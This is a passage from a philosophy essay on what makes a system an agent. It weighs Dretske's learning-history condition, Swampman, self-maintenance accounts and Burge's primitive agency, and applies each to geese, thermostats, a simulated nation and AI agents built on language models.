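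Rats, bees and infants a few months old pass this test for at least some of their behavior. A thermostat that learns from its own records to start the boiler early on cold nights may also pass. Butlin similarly objected that even a neural network that classifies images would meet a learning requirement.

Innate behaviour fails the restriction on the origin of a system's goals. *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* explains that although Lorenz's general theory of instinct has collapsed, animals do behave in fixed ways typical of their species, apparently without learning. In 1938 Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to her nest with her bill. If they took the egg away halfway through, she often completed the movement with nothing under her bill.

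Dretske denied that natural selection did for geese what training did for the rat. Strict auditions explain why a choir contains only people who can sing in tune, but not why any particular member can. Likewise, he held, selection explains why there are geese that make this movement, but not why this goose's nerves are connected as they are. On his view, the goose therefore does not roll the egg for a reason of her own.

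This is tolerable for a goose, which learns many other things, but harder to accept for an adult mayfly, which often lives for less than a day and has little time to learn. Other philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan, hold that natural selection gives inner states functions, so on their view the goose's movement and the mayfly's flight can have aims. They still have to explain why engineering can't give inner states functions in the same way.

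### Swampman and copies with a past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson said that Swampman could not recognise the friends, because he had never met them, and could not mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he had never learned the word. Davidson was writing about thought and meaning, but we can also ask whether Swampman is trying to reach the house when he walks towards it.

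On Dretske's account, Swampman is not an agent, at least at first. He has no past, so nothing in his brain causes his movements because of what it indicated in the past. Dretske accepted conclusions of this kind. He imagined lightning in a scrapyard producing a copy of his Toyota in which the pointer that looks like a fuel gauge never moves. He argued that the pointer is not broken, because nobody designed it to show the fuel level.

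The comparison is fair for gauges but less persuasive for Swampman. He will walk around a fallen branch, turn back if the bridge is out, and pass any outcome-devaluation test. Most people would call that trying to get home. Swampman is in effect a faithful copy of a brain, made of flesh rather than the nation's radios, so anyone who excludes the nation only because it has no history must exclude him too.

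The exclusion would not last long either. If the nation's body burns its hand on a kettle and avoids kettles afterwards, the nation has begun to learn and so begins to meet Dretske's condition. It might even meet the condition from the start, if copying a person passes on her learning history. Swampman resembled Davidson by accident, but the nation's designers deliberately copied a particular person, including the connections that her learning had produced.

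Denying this is hard to reconcile with how we usually describe AI agents. A company trains a language model once and then runs thousands of copies of the resulting file. No copy went through the training, but we naturally say that each behaves as it does because of what the model learned. During training, an internal state that registers a failed test may have come to cause further editing because editing at such moments led to reward. If a copy inherits that history, it edits code for a reason in roughly Dretske's sense. Engineers chose the rewards, but this does not distinguish the model from a rat that psychologists train with food pellets.

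An agent may meet Dretske's condition even when its goal comes from a user's instruction. The condition requires that the agent's inner states gained their control over behaviour through learning, not that the agent invented its goals. If a user asks an agent to find the cheapest train to Edinburgh, the goal is new and comes from her, but training may have given the states that register her request their control over what the agent does. Similarly, an employee gets many of her goals from a manager and pursues them using what she learned earlier.

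### Norms from self-maintenance

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde objected in 2009, in their paper *Defining Agency*, that most definitions take for granted the features they should explain. They proposed that a genuine agent must meet three conditions:

- Individuality: the system itself, and not an observer, marks it off from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, and does not merely undergo it.
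- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

One proposal defines an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and so helps to sustain itself. Its model case is a very simple cell, which constantly rebuilds its membrane and other parts from materials it takes in, and dies if it stops. When a bacterium swims towards sugar that it can use, the swimming helps to keep it alive, so the sugar is good for the bacterium whatever anyone thinks of it.

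A wall thermostat does not satisfy these restrictions. It does not build or repair its parts, and it will last as long in a cold room as in a warm one. If it leaves the room at 10 degrees, it has failed only by the standard of the person who set the dial. A robotic floor cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low comes a little closer, because its behaviour helps keep it running, but a factory made its body and a technician has to repair it.

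The account allows for innate behaviour, since a newborn that turns towards a nipple is keeping herself alive without having learned how. Behaviour that harms the animal is harder to accommodate. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears her body open. She is defending the hive, so one could say that the colony is the agent, or that an agent's behaviour need only sustain the agent on the whole. Human examples require stretching the account further. A hunger striker seems as much an agent as someone who eats lunch, but the account includes her only if she is said to be maintaining a commitment or a way of life instead of her body.

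Swampman meets this condition from his first breath, because he digests, heals and gets hungry. The condition concerns where a system's norms come from now, however the system originated. It therefore excludes the nation for a different reason. The citizens eat and sleep independently of the artificial body, and the calls continue whether or not the body finds anything useful. If the example were changed so that the body had to gather the citizens' food, and the calls stopped if it failed, the nation would have something at stake in what the body does and would be much harder to exclude.

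Current AI agents generally fail this condition. A language model's file stays the same whether the agent finds a good train or a bad one, and a company supplies the electricity and replaces broken chips. Training the model or giving it instructions does not change this. Barandiaran and colleagues say that their definition is not limited to living things, so an artificial system could pass. An agent that had to earn the money to rent its own servers, and stopped when it ran out, would come closer. But having to pay for its servers would not make a program any better at choosing means, planning or settling conflicts between goals, so it is unclear why this should make it an agent. A company meets the condition fairly well, because it recruits new staff as old ones leave and goes bankrupt if it fails for long enough.

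### Burge's whole organisms

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, says that philosophers have usually started from human intentional action, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms. Tyler Burge started with simpler forms in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009). He holds that an organism acts when the whole organism produces coordinated behaviour that serves its natural functions, such as eating, fleeing or mating. One of his simplest examples is a paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by coordinating the beating of thousands of tiny hairs. Digestion also serves an animal, but a part of the animal does it, so the whole animal does not digest in the sense in which it walks.

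Burge's condition is looser than the functionalist ones in that it doesn't require representation. He doubts that a paramecium perceives or represents anything, yet he allows that it acts, so he drops the first of List and Pettit's three conditions. His condition is also stricter, because read literally it admits only organisms. Innate behaviour can count as action, so the goose acts when she reaches for an egg, though not when her heart beats. Whether Swampman qualifies depends on what a natural function is. If a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it, Swampman's traits have no functions. If it is what the trait contributes to the creature's life now, they have the same functions as Davidson's.

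An AI agent fails a condition that requires behaviour to come from a whole organism, because it is not an organism. The condition could instead require only that behaviour come from the system as a whole. Sending a finished report to the user would then be something a language-model agent does, while moving data between chips would merely happen in it. But it is unclear whether the whole is the model, the program around it, or a single run of both. The looser condition is also too easy to pass. A thermostat would pass because it hardly has subsystems with behaviour of their own, so everything it does comes from the whole device. A nation would also pass if its people's millions of calls combined to make one body reach for a cup.

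### What a functionalist can accept

Functionalists disagree about how far they can adopt these restrictions. Putnam, a functionalist, stated his clause in functional terms, as a ban on parts with a certain organisation. Schwitzgebel calls it an unjustified exception to an otherwise clean theory. He seems right, since functionalists are not supposed to care what fills a role. A functionalist can consistently add a clause about parts, but needs a reason other than disliking the result without it.

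Dretske's condition divides functionalists more sharply. Some hold that a state's role includes what it is for, in the sense in which a heart is for pumping blood, and that history settles what it is for. They can accept a requirement about origin and deny that Swampman is an agent. Those who define roles by present causes and effects cannot accept such a requirement, because two systems could then be identical in every role and still differ in whether they are agents. Pettit's account belongs with the second group. He remarks that an agent typically pursues its goals because it was "selected or designed to do so", but he treats design and selection alike, and his bottle-righting robot was only designed.

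The self-maintenance condition is the easiest to combine with functionalism, because it describes something a system does now. But it may not be purely a matter of organisation. A cell remade in metal might no longer build itself, just as Chalmers's metal stomach would no longer digest. If so, the condition depends on chemistry, and an exact functional copy of an organism could fail it. Otherwise, List could adopt the condition and remain a functionalist. He would still count companies and states as agents, but not the robot that stands bottles upright.
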